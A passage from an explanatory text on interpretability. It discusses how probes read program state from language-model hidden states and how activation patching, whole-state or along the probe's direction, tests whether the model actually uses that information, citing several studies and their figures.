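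When this readout fails, the model may still be using the hidden state. When the code is present, later layers can combine the hidden state with information from other tokens, but the shortened prompt removes those tokens. The model still gave the right final answer for 17.7% of the programs that never reached the second point, compared with 10% for random guessing.

Programs failed differently depending on what made them harder. When function calls were nested three deep instead of one, the share of programs that reached the second point fell from about 79% to 40%, although probes could read the answer at about the same layer as before. When programs had four arithmetic steps instead of two, the share that reached the second point but still ended in a wrong answer rose from 25.4% to 47.5%. The model can therefore output a wrong answer even when both it and the probe could read the right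 one at an earlier layer. Mixing the earlier hidden state back in, two layers later, corrected 47.8% of a sample of such errors across all kinds of program.

### What a successful patch shows

Replacing a whole hidden state changes every signal in it. If a state from a passing program makes an agent stop editing, the cause might be the passing code, an easier task or a longer conversation. Replacing the state near the end of the model is also almost certain to change the output. Jiang found that replacing the hidden state after the second-to-last layer of a small Mamba model restored 97.5% of the difference in the score for the right parity. Replacing it after the last layer restores 100% by construction.

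Comparing a patch with one from an unrelated run helps show how much of its effect depends on what was copied. Chen and colleagues compared programs that used a loop with versions that wrote out each step. For 69 pairs in which the model scored the right digit higher on the loop version, they copied the output of two late MLPs from the loop run into the written-out run, which closed 82.6% of the gap in score. Copying an MLP output from a random program closed 29.5%, so part of the effect did not depend on using the matching program. The matched patch corrected 13 of 70 wrong answers, and the random one corrected none.

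A narrower patch changes only what the probe reads. If s is the probe's score on the other run, leaving out the constant, the smallest change that gives the hidden state the same score is

Δh = (s − w·h) w / ‖w‖²

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared patches along the probe's direction with patches of the whole hidden state and of its main directions of variation. Their models had to predict the next symbol in sequences produced by a hidden process that switches between states. Even a patch limited to the probe's direction changes any other signal that shares that direction. It can also mislead by affecting the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which changing part of a hidden state had this effect.

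Dai and colleagues found that probes could read the state of the process in the first few layers of Qwen3-1.7B. But for slow, noisy processes, even replacing the whole hidden state in those layers (patching) did not change the prediction as expected. The later layers may have rebuilt the information from other tokens. Probes also scored well in OLMo-2-1B, but patching failed completely.

A model can also use the same information for some inputs and not for others. Probes on Qwen3-1.7B could easily read predictions based on which symbol usually follows which, for every kind of sequence tested. Patching this information changed the model's output when the latest symbol predicted the next one well, but had almost no effect when the model had to combine evidence from many earlier symbols. A model could likewise use the program state that a probe reads in short functions but not in long ones,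 so a successful patch on one kind of program needs to be repeated on others.
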